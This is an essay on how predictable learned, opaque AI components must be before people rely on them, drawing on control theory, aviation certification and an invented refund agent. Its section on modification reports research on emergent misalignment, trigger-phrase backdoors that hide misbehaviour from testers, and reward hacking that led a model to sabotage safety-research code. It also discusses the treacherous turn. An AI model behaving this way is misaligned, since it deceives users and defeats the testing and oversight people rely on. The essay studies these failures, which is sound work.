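# How Predictable Must the Learned Parts of an AI System Be?

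## Why goals need means that behave predictably

People and machines reach their goals through means such as tools, instruments, employees and software, so their success depends on how those means respond. In traditional engineering, a designer chooses how a part responds and can explain where that response comes from. Many parts of modern AI systems come instead from a training procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the part's outputs score well. Nobody can tell from reading those settings what the part will do next. Anyone who wants to rely on such a part has to decide how predictable it must be for their purpose, and then find out whether it meets that standard.

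Cooling a room shows why predictability matters. A woman is in a room at 26 degrees and wants it at 21. A valve on the wall feeds cold water to a cooling unit, and when she turns it clockwise, more cold water flows and the air cools. Her goal is a room at 21 degrees, and her plan is to turn the valve clockwise until the room gets there. The mechanism is the valve, pipe and cooling coil, and the result is the temperature the room ends up at. The plan connects her goal to the mechanism, and it rests on the conditional belief that if she turns the valve clockwise, the temperature will fall.

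Suppose the valve's effect now changes from one turn to the next. Sometimes it cools the room, sometimes it heats it, and sometimes it does nothing, and she can find no pattern. She still has her goal and can still turn the valve, but she has no reason to turn it one way rather than the other. Planning means ranking actions by what they would lead to, and she can't do that when she can't anticipate what a turn will do. She didn't need to know any thermodynamics to plan before, and she would have quickly adapted to a valve fitted backwards, because she could still have learned what each turn would do.

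The woman is a goal-directed system, meaning one that selects actions because of the results it expects them to have. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Goal-Directedness* describes the typical parts of such a system as an internal picture of the desired state, a picture of the current state, and a plan for getting from one to the other. The boundary is not sharp, and *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) places simple physical systems, organisms and language models on one continuum. But every system that acts on expected results depends, as the woman does, on a mechanism that behaves as expected.

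### Luck, control and feedback

She might still get a cool room with the erratic valve. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, explains why that would not count as control. His example is Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie did what he intended, but he would have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher. On Shepherd's account, an agent's degree of control over an outcome is its success rate across a large and well-selected set of circumstances in which it tries for that outcome.

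The definition makes control a matter of degree, measured against a stated standard. Shepherd imagines a darts player who throws in 100 sets of circumstances and hits the bullseye 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. We can say how much control he has only once we specify how close is close enough and under which conditions he is throwing. Shepherd is writing about agents, but the point also applies to their tools. If the valve fails in a third of the circumstances that matter, the woman can cool the room in at most two thirds of them unless she has another way to do it.

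An obvious objection is that she can watch the thermometer. If a turn heats the room, she turns the valve back. Feedback of this kind does rescue many plans, and control theorists have worked out how far the rescue goes. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1976), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed for a simple system that once uncertainty about its parameters passes a certain threshold, no optimal long-run control policy exists. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, generalised the result with a model that fits the valve rather well:

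X(n+1) = a · (X(n) + B(n) · U(n))

Here X is the distance from the target and U is the correction the controller chooses. The number a is the factor by which the error grows at each step if nobody intervenes. B is the strength of the correction's actual effect, which chance redraws at every step. The controller sees the current error and knows the odds for B, but does not know the next draw. In this model, feedback can keep the average squared error within bounds if

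1 + (mean of B)² / (variance of B) > a²

and cannot if the left side is smaller than the right. When the standard deviation of the effect equals its mean, the controller can cope with errors that grow by up to about 41 per cent a step. When the standard deviation is twice the mean, the limit drops to about 12 per cent. If the mean is zero, so that on average a turn of the valve neither heats nor cools, no growth at all is tolerable by this standard. A stricter demand is a guarantee that the error stays within fixed limits with probability one. Ranade and Sahai proved that no strategy can give that guarantee for a growing error if the range of possible effects includes zero.

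So a plan can work even when its means vary a good deal. How much variation it can tolerate depends on how fast problems compound and on whether the planner wants good results on average or a guarantee. But the model assumes that the controller knows the odds for B, whereas someone who relies on a part nobody understands usually has only a record of its past behavior, under conditions that may not last.

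### Learned components and the conditions under which they work

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour came from training on data or reward rather than from a designer. A component is *opaque* when nobody can yet derive its behaviour from its internal workings. The large neural networks in current AI systems are both learned and opaque. A straight line fitted to twenty data points is also learned, but it isn't opaque, because anyone can work out its predictions from its slope and intercept.

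An analogy from economics describes the position of someone who uses an opaque part. In the chapter "The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws", Haavelmo (1944) imagined testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests give an accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, which a driver can use to hold any speed he likes. But the relation doesn't explain how the car works inside, and it may stop holding as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little "autonomy", which he measured by the share of conceivable arrangements of the world in which a relation would hold. The laws of friction have a lot of autonomy because they hold whatever the rest of the car is doing.

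He also distinguished autonomy from persistence. A fragile relation can hold for years if nothing disturbs it, but those years are poor evidence of what it will do after a disturbance. Likewise, a learned component may have a spotless record only because nothing has disturbed it.

The *operating envelope* is the range of inputs and conditions that a claim about a component covers. For the throttle relation, it is this car, in good repair, on a flat, dry road. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs on which a component was trained or tested and those it receives in use, as when the driver comes to a wet hill. A trained network whose settings stay fixed does not wear out as a car does, so its old record usually stops applying because its inputs have shifted.

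EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, already asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which includes work from the German Aerospace Center, developers have no further guidance on how to define these domains, so the paper offers them a tabular language for doing so. The paper separates the domain of the whole system from that of the learned part inside it.

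### Where learned components sit in real systems

In a car with automated driving, a learned component may turn camera images into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Planning software then uses the list to decide when to brake. Even if the planning software is faultless, the car can still hit a pedestrian who is missing from the list, because the plan relies on the learned component for its information about the current state.

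A language model that calls tools produces text in an agreed format, and ordinary software treats that text as an instruction to search a database, run a program or send a payment. The model chooses the steps and carries out some of them, so its errors can affect both the plan and its execution.

Developers use other learned components before the system is released. They often train a scorer to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a second model to produce answers that score highly. Customers may never use the scorer, but its mistakes can persist in the behavior of the model it helped train.

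A planner may also use a learned *world model*, which predicts the result of each available action. In the cooling example, the world model corresponds to the woman's belief about what the valve does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term for quite different things, from learned simulators to models that generate video, and that a useful world model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

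A cautious designer cannot fully avoid this last component by leaving it out of a capable agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that accepts goals made of up to *n* successive sub-goals and reaches them nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They proved that an observer can reconstruct the probabilities of the environment's responses to actions by offering the agent either-or goals and noting which branch it pursues. The agent's behaviour therefore contains this information whether or not anyone built a world model into it. The reconstruction gets more accurate as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and that the environment's probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and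 Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the first assumption.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events, where a worried owner would most want it to be strong. For a perfect agent and goals of 51 steps, the bound of Richens and colleagues puts the reconstructed probability of an event within 0.1 of the truth when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.01, the bound allows an error of about 0.02, so the agent's implicit estimate could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.03. So an agent can be very good at reaching its goals and still have learned almost nothing about rare events.

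### The black-box dispute

*Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, a 2018 post by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, was an early argument that nobody can responsibly build on parts whose inner workings nobody understands. The writer had been sending feedback to entrants in a prize competition for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. The post compares this research to building a bridge. The builders have materials they understand on the near bank, such as mathematics and computer science. Things like desire, empathy and respect are on the far bank, and they would be very useful in the bridge, but nobody knows how they work inside.

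The post argues that training a network to imitate human values and using the imitation as a building block does not avoid the difficulty, even if the imitation passes many tests. Its reasons include adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets them wrong, and the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. According to the post, the builders must understand human values well enough to make sure that the imitation's behaviour is "based on the right reasons".

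One commenter, writing as a software architect, argued that no component is fully specified early in a design, so it is a weak objection that this one is still vague. Stronger objections would be that nobody could secure the component, or that building it is as hard as the whole project. Someone replied that software is a poor model for alignment, which is more like fundamental science, where understanding has to come step by step. The first commenter also argued that a component that agreed exactly with people about what is valuable would steer them where they wanted to go, with or without a treacherous turn. That is true, but it assumes the agreement exists, and according to the post, testing probably couldn't establish that.

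In another reply, one commenter distinguished black boxes whose behaviour we have good grounds to predict from those we can hardly reason about, and took the post as a warning against the second kind. Another commenter suggested that formal proofs about the learning algorithm could provide grounds for prediction. Even if a developer could not check everything a network had learned, the proofs could show that its knowledge was fairly robust under certain conditions. The response in the thread was that this is possible but very hard.

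Both sides want a reason beyond a good test record to expect the component to keep behaving as it should. They disagree about whether that reason has to come from inside the component. The woman with the valve relies on a part she does not understand, which gives some support to the defenders of black boxes. But the valve's makers did understand it, and with a large network there may be no one whose understanding users can rely on. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the behaviour of general-purpose models is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

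Pilots and AI researchers have since made versions of the same argument. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European pilots' association ECA considers systems unsuitable for the aviation uses under discussion if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. *Giving AIs safe motivations* lists ways to address the problem for AI more generally. Developers could build more transparent agents from parts that remain black boxes, make the parts less opaque, or replace current machine learning with a paradigm that is easier to interpret.

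### A refund agent

An invented case will serve to try these arguments out. An online shop uses a language-model agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a day. Each request takes ten steps:

1. Read the customer's message.
2. Find the customer's account.
3. Find the order.
4. Check the delivery record.
5. Look for earlier refunds on the same order.
6. Pick out the refund rule that applies.
7. Decide whether the claim qualifies.
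8. Work out the amount.
9. Send the payment instruction.
10. Write back to the customer.

The shop's owner wants correct refunds and, separately, no large wrong payments. An agent that is often a few pence out fails at the first goal but may never fail at the second. One that is right all month and then pays one customer fifty times the price of a kettle fails at the second, though nearly all its refunds were correct.

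She wrote the refund rules and can read the shop's payment software line by line. The language model is an opaque learned component. She did not train it, and its supplier cannot work out from its settings what it will do with tomorrow's messages. She has a trial run on last spring's requests, which were in English and concerned kitchen goods. That operating envelope will change in the autumn, when the shop starts selling furniture, which is delivered in several parcels and returned in fewer. She also has a poor measure of the model's errors, because customers who receive too little write to complain, but most who receive too much do not.

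## How engineered mechanisms become predictable, and what training omits

The shop's payment software and the cooling valve are predictable because people arranged them to be. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, argued in *The Dappled World* (1999) that regular behaviour is rare in nature and usually depends on such an arrangement, even where physicists speak of laws. She called the arrangement a "nomological machine". Its components have stable capacities and a fixed layout, and it behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly in a stable environment. A capacity is what a thing tends to contribute whatever else is happening, as cold water tends to take up heat.

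Cartwright qualified each of these conditions with "enough", and shielding often makes the environment stable enough. In the cooling example, the pipes keep the water away from everything but the coil, and closed windows keep out the summer air. If someone lights a stove in the room, turning the valve clockwise may no longer lower the temperature, even though the water still has its full capacity to cool.

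James Woodward, also a philosopher of science, argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a relation is useful to someone who wants to change things if it has *invariance*, meaning that it would still hold if someone intervened on the quantities in it. Invariance always has a range, much like Haavelmo's autonomy. The force in a spring, for example, is proportional to how far someone stretches it only until the spring deforms. Woodward also described *modularity*, which means that someone can change one mechanism in a system without changing the others. If the woman fits a fan behind the coil, a turn of the valve still lets through as much water as before, so she can work out what the altered system will do before she runs it.

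Cartwright disputed that real mechanisms are generally modular. One of her counterexamples was a car's carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber fixes several relations between fuel and air. Nobody can change one of these relations alone, because the designers saved space and material by making one part do several jobs. Her example suggests that modularity takes extra space and material, which engineers accept when they want to know in advance what a change will do.

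### Noise margins in digital circuits

Digital electronics shows how designers get predictable behaviour from very long chains of imperfect parts. Every voltage in a real circuit is slightly wrong, because wires pick up interference and no two transistors are identical. In a classic family of 5-volt chips called TTL, the manufacturer promises that a gate will treat any input below 0.8 volts as a 0 and any input above 2.0 volts as a 1. The manufacturer also promises that the gate's own output will be at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The outputs meet a stricter standard than the inputs, and the difference is the *noise margin*:

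margin for a 0 = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 volts

margin for a 1 = 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 volts

Suppose a 0 travels along a row of gates that pass on the value they receive. The signal leaves the first gate at 0.4 volts, interference adds 0.3, and the signal reaches the second gate at 0.7. That is still below 0.8, so the second gate removes the error by sending out a 0 at 0.4 volts or less. The same thing happens at the thousandth gate. In a row of analogue amplifiers that copied the voltage exactly, ten disturbances of 0.3 volts in the same direction would add up to 3 volts, more than enough to turn a 0 into a 1.

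Restoration works because the gate's response is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so near a clean 0 or 1, a change in the input produces a much smaller change in the output. With restoration, small reductions in noise also make errors much rarer. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 volts, it exceeds the margin in the harmful direction about 3 times in 100,000. Halving the noise reduces that to about 6 times in 10 million billion.

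If interference adds 0.5 volts, the signal arrives at 0.9 volts, and the manufacturer no longer guarantees the result. A circuit that samples a signal just as the signal changes can also hover between 0 and 1 before settling. Designers can make long delays extremely rare but can't rule them out.

Restoration needs a small set of legal values and errors that usually stay close to the right one. The refund agent's errors aren't like that. If the agent confuses order 48213 with order 48231 at the third step, it passes on a valid order number, and the fourth step fetches the wrong delivery record without any sign of an error. Ordinary software can reject a number with a missing digit, but it can't detect that a well-formed number refers to another customer's order.

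### Design, search and the sorting example

A gate's data sheet is what Alex Flint (2020), in *Search versus design*, called a "helpful story", a simple description that is accurate enough that someone who treats the part as being that simple will not be harmed or surprised. Flint called a part together with such a description an "abstraction layer". For example, a programmer can use a database by thinking about rows and tables, without knowing where the computer stores each bit.

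Flint describes designers as alternating between construction, in which they put materials together and find out how they behave, and factorisation, in which they reorganise what they have built into pieces that each have a simple, accurate description. Too much construction produces a tangle that nobody can safely extend, and if designers factorise too early, they fix the boundaries between pieces before they understand the problem. While writing a small program, Flint noted a case in which a description failed. A remote service returned an error code that by convention means "permission denied", so he spent time changing how his program logged in. He found by experiment that the service also returned this code for projects that did not exist yet.

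Training constructs and evaluates a network but doesn't factorise it, which would mean breaking it down into parts that have accurate descriptions of their own. Each training step changes the network in whatever direction improves the score, whether or not people could follow the result. Flint argued that the great majority of possible programs are tangled, so a process that doesn't select for comprehensibility will almost always produce a tangled one. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs is simple to describe from the outside, since it takes a picture and returns a label and a probability, but nobody can yet factorise it. Even the outside description is doubtful by Flint's standard, because a slightly altered picture can surprise anyone who relies on it.

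Flint's main example is sorting whole numbers when a single wrong output would kill many living beings. The task suits a learned component unusually well because the trainer knows exactly what a correct answer is, can generate unlimited examples and knows the full range of possible inputs. But even if the network passes every test, those tests include a longest list and a largest number, and the results alone give no firm grounds for trusting the network far beyond them. Flint wrote that he would want to take the network apart and note what each piece did until he had something like a program that he could check.

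We can do that check on an ordinary sorting program from the start. One simple method takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already sorted. A list of one number is in order, and if the first *k* numbers are in order, then after the next insertion the first *k* + 1 are too. This argument holds for any list that fits in memory, including lists longer than anyone has tried.

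Readers of the post raised several objections. One said they would choose the network over a human sorter if it had passed several million tests and the distribution did not shift. Flint called that a low bar, and the reader replied that society already uses it for nuclear reactors and factory safety. The reader also thought the example got its force from the artificial condition that many lives depend on sorting a list perfectly. They argued that such a system should be redesigned, whether a person or a network does the sorting.

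Flint accepted that the condition was unrealistic, but he argued that some conditions must hold at every step. For example, an advanced AI system should never push the Earth's temperature outside the range people can survive, and he thought we could establish that only by knowing how the system works. The reader answered that a system would not rethink its aims before every small action, and that the danger was more that its aims might change in some strange situation, as a loyal assistant's might after a long time without food.

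Redesign is good advice for the refund agent, since the shop can survive a wrong refund and can limit payments. But the limit then has to work every time. Flint made a similar point when he asked whether a programmer can trust arithmetic, or the function that finds the larger of two numbers. Redesign reduces the number of parts that need near-perfect trust, and engineers can use designed parts where that trust is still needed.

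Another reader objected that search can also produce modular things, as evolution did with organs and cells. Flint agreed, but pointed out that people have studied trees for centuries without fully understanding them, because trees come without documentation. Designed objects can also be baffling, as a crate of smartphones would have been to Isaac Newton. Flint replied that comprehensibility is a property of an object together with its documentation, and that engineers can shape the object to make good documentation possible.

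A further question in the comments was whether a thing works *because of* the description or because it scored well in an evaluation. Someone could train a network and a matching explanation together, and the explanation might still have nothing to do with why the network works. Flint conceded that a search over such pairs would have no way to distinguish a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. He proposed automating design so that the object and its description develop together, piece by piece, but this remained a call for research.

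### What happens when someone changes one part

Engineers depend on modularity most when they modify something. They expect a local change to have a bounded effect, so they work out which other parts it could reach and retest those. This often goes wrong. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the space the programmers had given it. Designed software can also fail when its operating conditions change, but within seven weeks investigators had traced this failure to that number and could list the other values the programmers had left unprotected.

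Nobody can tell in advance which behaviors a change to a large network will affect. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed how far a narrow change can spread. The researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, meaning they trained the already trained model further, on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asks for code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the hole. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers.

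On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people, harmful or deceptive. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6 per cent, which probably better reflects how widely the behaviour had spread. A later version in *Nature* (2026) reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

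The control experiments are more informative than the headline rate. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security class. The code was insecure in both the original and the security-class examples, so someone who checked only the code would have missed the difference that mattered. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase appeared and almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

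Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) noted in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published had found it highly surprising. They reproduced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters.

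Researchers have since found partial explanations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to kinds of character in the text the model learned from. One of them, a "toxic persona", became more active after the harmful fine-tuning, and adjusting it strengthened or weakened the misbehaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise changes in its other answers. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave generally, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the network.

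The effect doesn't require deliberately harmful examples either. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was rewarded. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

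These results give developers some idea of which changes will spread, but not yet a bound on the effect of a given change. If the refund agent's supplier fine-tunes the model to be firmer with suspicious claims, the owner can't assume the model will still pick the right rule or calculate the right amount. She would have to test all ten steps again.

### Opaque things that people already trust

Flint thought that tests alone might be enough for simple artefacts, but that people must understand sophisticated ones before trusting them. This is too strong as a general rule. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane worked out its main mechanism only in 1971. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how they work. Medicines regulators want trials showing that a drug is safe and effective, but don't insist on knowing how it works.

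Several things make up for the missing explanation. Every tablet contains the same molecule, human bodies are similar, and decades of use reveal rare harms. Thalidomide shows what happens when one of these conditions fails. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in an estimated 10,000 or more babies before manufacturers began withdrawing it in the early 1960s. The molecule had not changed, but its good record came from patients who were not pregnant, and nobody had properly tested it in those who were.

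Guide dogs are opaque too. Their trainers work with familiar breeds, observe each dog for months and reject many. A new Labrador will be much like earlier Labradors, and the ways it might fail, such as chasing a cat, are familiar.

Nobody can derive a pilot's next decision from the state of their brain either. In the United States, an airline pilot normally needs 1,500 flying hours to qualify, then faces regular medical examinations and simulator checks. Examiners also know a great deal about people in general, including that they get tired, misread instruments in certain ways, and nearly always want to survive the flight. That last assumption failed in 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed his illness locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

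A new version of a language model has some of this support. A popular model may answer more requests in its first week than a pilot handles in a career, but that use tests the model only on what people happened to ask, and nobody checks most of the answers. A new version also resembles its predecessor, since developers reuse much of the design and training data. This resemblance is weak evidence that the new version will behave the same way, because the fine-tuning experiments show that training on a few thousand examples can change behaviour in unrelated areas. A new version is more like a chemical relative of a known drug than a fresh batch of the same drug. Developers also often replace a model after months, before it can build up a record like aspirin's.

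A model is easier to trust than a pilot in one respect. If its settings stay fixed, developers can test exactly the same model a million times, including in emergencies too dangerous to stage with people. But any fault they miss will be in every copy.

So people can reasonably rely on things they don't understand, provided other evidence makes up for the lack of understanding. The shop owner's trial remains relevant to kitchen goods if her supplier lets her keep the same version of the model. It provides little evidence about furniture, just as a drug trial without pregnant women provides little evidence about the drug's effects during pregnancy.

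### How certifiers treat learned components

Civil aviation has the most developed rules for deciding when a part is predictable enough. American and European regulators require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. They also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, so designers rely on redundancy as well.

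The figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures of aircraft systems. That gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators then assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred potential failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

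10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and whether testing could ever demonstrate such a rate is a separate problem. For software, regulators accept evidence about the development process instead of requiring a measured failure rate, usually under a standard called DO-178C. The standard sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

Many of these objectives concern *traceability*. Developers must connect each requirement for the system to more detailed requirements, then to lines of source code and to tests. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this documentation and verification as the foundation of aviation software certification. Tracing from code back to requirements exposes code that serves no stated requirement. In her payment software, the shop owner could find the line that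 stops a refund from exceeding the price of the order and the test that exercises it, but she couldn't find the settings in the language model that correspond to any of her refund rules.

Another DO-178C check loses most of its value for neural networks. At the standard's highest level, developers must show that their tests exercise every decision in the code. The program that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so a handful of inputs can exercise nearly all of it. The developers would pass the check without learning much about the network's behaviour.

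The industry acknowledges the gap. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE to the American aviation regulator, contrasts software that people design for other people to read with a learned design that is "not directly traceable to functional needs". *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) judges the older requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems.

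The two bodies are writing a standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, to fill this gap. Its seventh draft covers only supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, and only components that stop learning before they enter service. Developers would define a boundary around the learned component and its data processing, and use existing standards for everything outside it. They would have to set requirements for performance and data quality, and could not use the standard if the safety assessment required more than level C, the level normally associated with "major" failures. The draft leaves reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, for a later issue, so it would exclude a language model that its supplier had tuned in that way.

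Publication has been delayed. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

EASA set similar limits in its concept paper of March 2024. At the two most critical levels, it would initially accept no components trained by supervised learning. For unsupervised learning, where the data come without correct answers, it would start at level D. The table shows how these limits relate to the usual probability targets.

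| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Usual software level | Learned components EASA would initially accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | None |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | None |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | Supervised learning |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | Supervised or unsupervised learning |

For air traffic control software, the draft standard goes one level above EASA's limit. EASA is cautious because it has little operational experience and because there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives. It assumes that developers may be unable to open the "AI black box" completely. Its framework does not require full understanding for approval, and it includes measures to deal with the remaining risk.

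In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of the paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA is also preparing formal rules. It proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that responses to the public comments were still pending. A second proposal would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

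The closest equivalent for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends the standards for faults in vehicle electronics and for systems that are unsafe even when nothing has broken. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its training data to meet them and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification sets no single figure like aviation's 10⁻⁹, so manufacturers have to justify a target for each use.

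How much evidence a component needs also depends on whether someone checks its output. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that a tool people rely on without such checks should meet a standard that matches the risk. Under that principle, the refund agent would need little evidence behind it if it drafted letters that a clerk checks in full, and much more if it sent payment instructions straight to the bank.

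## Choosing what must be predictable: actions, results or limits

Before the shop owner gathers evidence that her refund agent is predictable enough, she has to decide what she wants to predict about it. She might want to predict its exact output, the result it will bring about, a limit it will never cross, how often it will fail, or which cases it will fail on. A component can be predictable in one of these ways but not the others, and each kind of prediction has a different use.

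A pocket calculator's exact output is predictable. Anyone with a pencil can work out before pressing the keys that 17 × 24 will give 408, so an accountant can build further calculations on the answer and an auditor can redo them. The shop's payment software is predictable in the same way.

Someone who posts a parcel to her sister usually predicts only the result. She doesn't know which vans or depots will handle it, but she expects it to arrive by Friday, so she can tell her sister to be at home.

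A circuit breaker enforces a limit. Nobody knows how much current a household will draw, but the breaker will cut off current that would overheat the wires. An electrician can therefore choose wiring that carries the most current the breaker allows, without knowing which appliances the family will use.

A builder who buys 10,000 screws with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can expect about ten bad ones and order spares, but he can't tell from the rate which screws are bad. A phone's face recognition may fail far more often than the screws, but if it fails only when the owner wears a scarf, she knows when to type her code instead.

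In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lexin Zhou and colleagues separate the last two kinds with six imaginary self-driving cars, all of which score 62.5 per cent on average. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so a passenger can check the map or the weather before deciding whether to travel. Two more depend on both. Bends and fog give no simple clue to how the remaining two will perform, so the passenger can't plan around them in the same way.

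The paper also shows that a predictable output doesn't make failures predictable. Suppose a classifier gives every picture the same label. Anyone can predict its output, but predicting which pictures it will get wrong requires knowing the right labels, which the classifier was meant to provide.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

People can sometimes predict a result much better than the actions that lead to it, especially when the person acting is more skilled than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, gave a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak player who believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than some ordinary grandmaster would still guess the same next move for both, the best one he can find himself. His belief changes only his forecast of how the game will end.

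Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, but he is confident they will arrive at the airport. He would expect the same if the friend lived across town and had to take completely different roads.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of knowledge after Vernor Vinge, a novelist whose editor told him that nobody could write the kind of story he had attempted, about a human with amplified intelligence. The argument is that anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So programmers who build a machine that plays better than they do cannot foresee all its moves.

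Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* has to be about what people can foresee with the time and tools they have. As one reader pointed out, people could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper, though this would take an absurd amount of time. The principle also doesn't hold in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where both sides may already know the best moves, so a cleverer player can't surprise anyone.

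Another objection, raised in *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, is that a coin isn't intelligent, even though no single toss is predictable and about half of a long series will be heads. Arbital answers this with a thought experiment about a program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecast for any single move is therefore the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly, because an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something she missed.

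The forecast for a series of coin tosses follows from the odds for each toss, and the same is true of the builder's screws. The observer predicts that Deep Blue will win because she knows it selects moves for what they lead to. Her forecast can't come from the odds she gives each move, because she would give the same odds for RandomBlue's moves.

For the drive to the airport, Yudkowsky had to know that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan well enough to get him there, and knew the city. If the friend plans badly or doesn't know the roads, they may arrive late. A mistake about what the friend wants is worse. A friend who secretly wants his guest to stay another day can use all his skill and local knowledge to make sure the guest misses the plane, and the guest can't tell from the turns that something is wrong, because he couldn't judge them in the first place.

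This can happen even when the aim isn't hostile. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. For example, if the refund agent were rewarded in training for satisfying customers, it might learn to do so by giving away too much of the shop's money.

Deep Blue's programmers were in a better position than the shop owner because they knew their machine's aim, having built the criterion for scoring positions into it. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists this complex evaluation function among the reasons for the machine's success. The owner of a learned component has to infer its aim, if it has one, from how developers trained it and what it has done so far.

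One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought this was unremarkable. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep a room at about 20, but nobody can predict when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people come in. The commenter added that we can recognise such a system even if it is a black box, because the result stays the same while the actions vary. So a track record can partly replace knowing the system's aim, but only for the conditions the record covers, as with Haavelmo's car on its flat, dry road.

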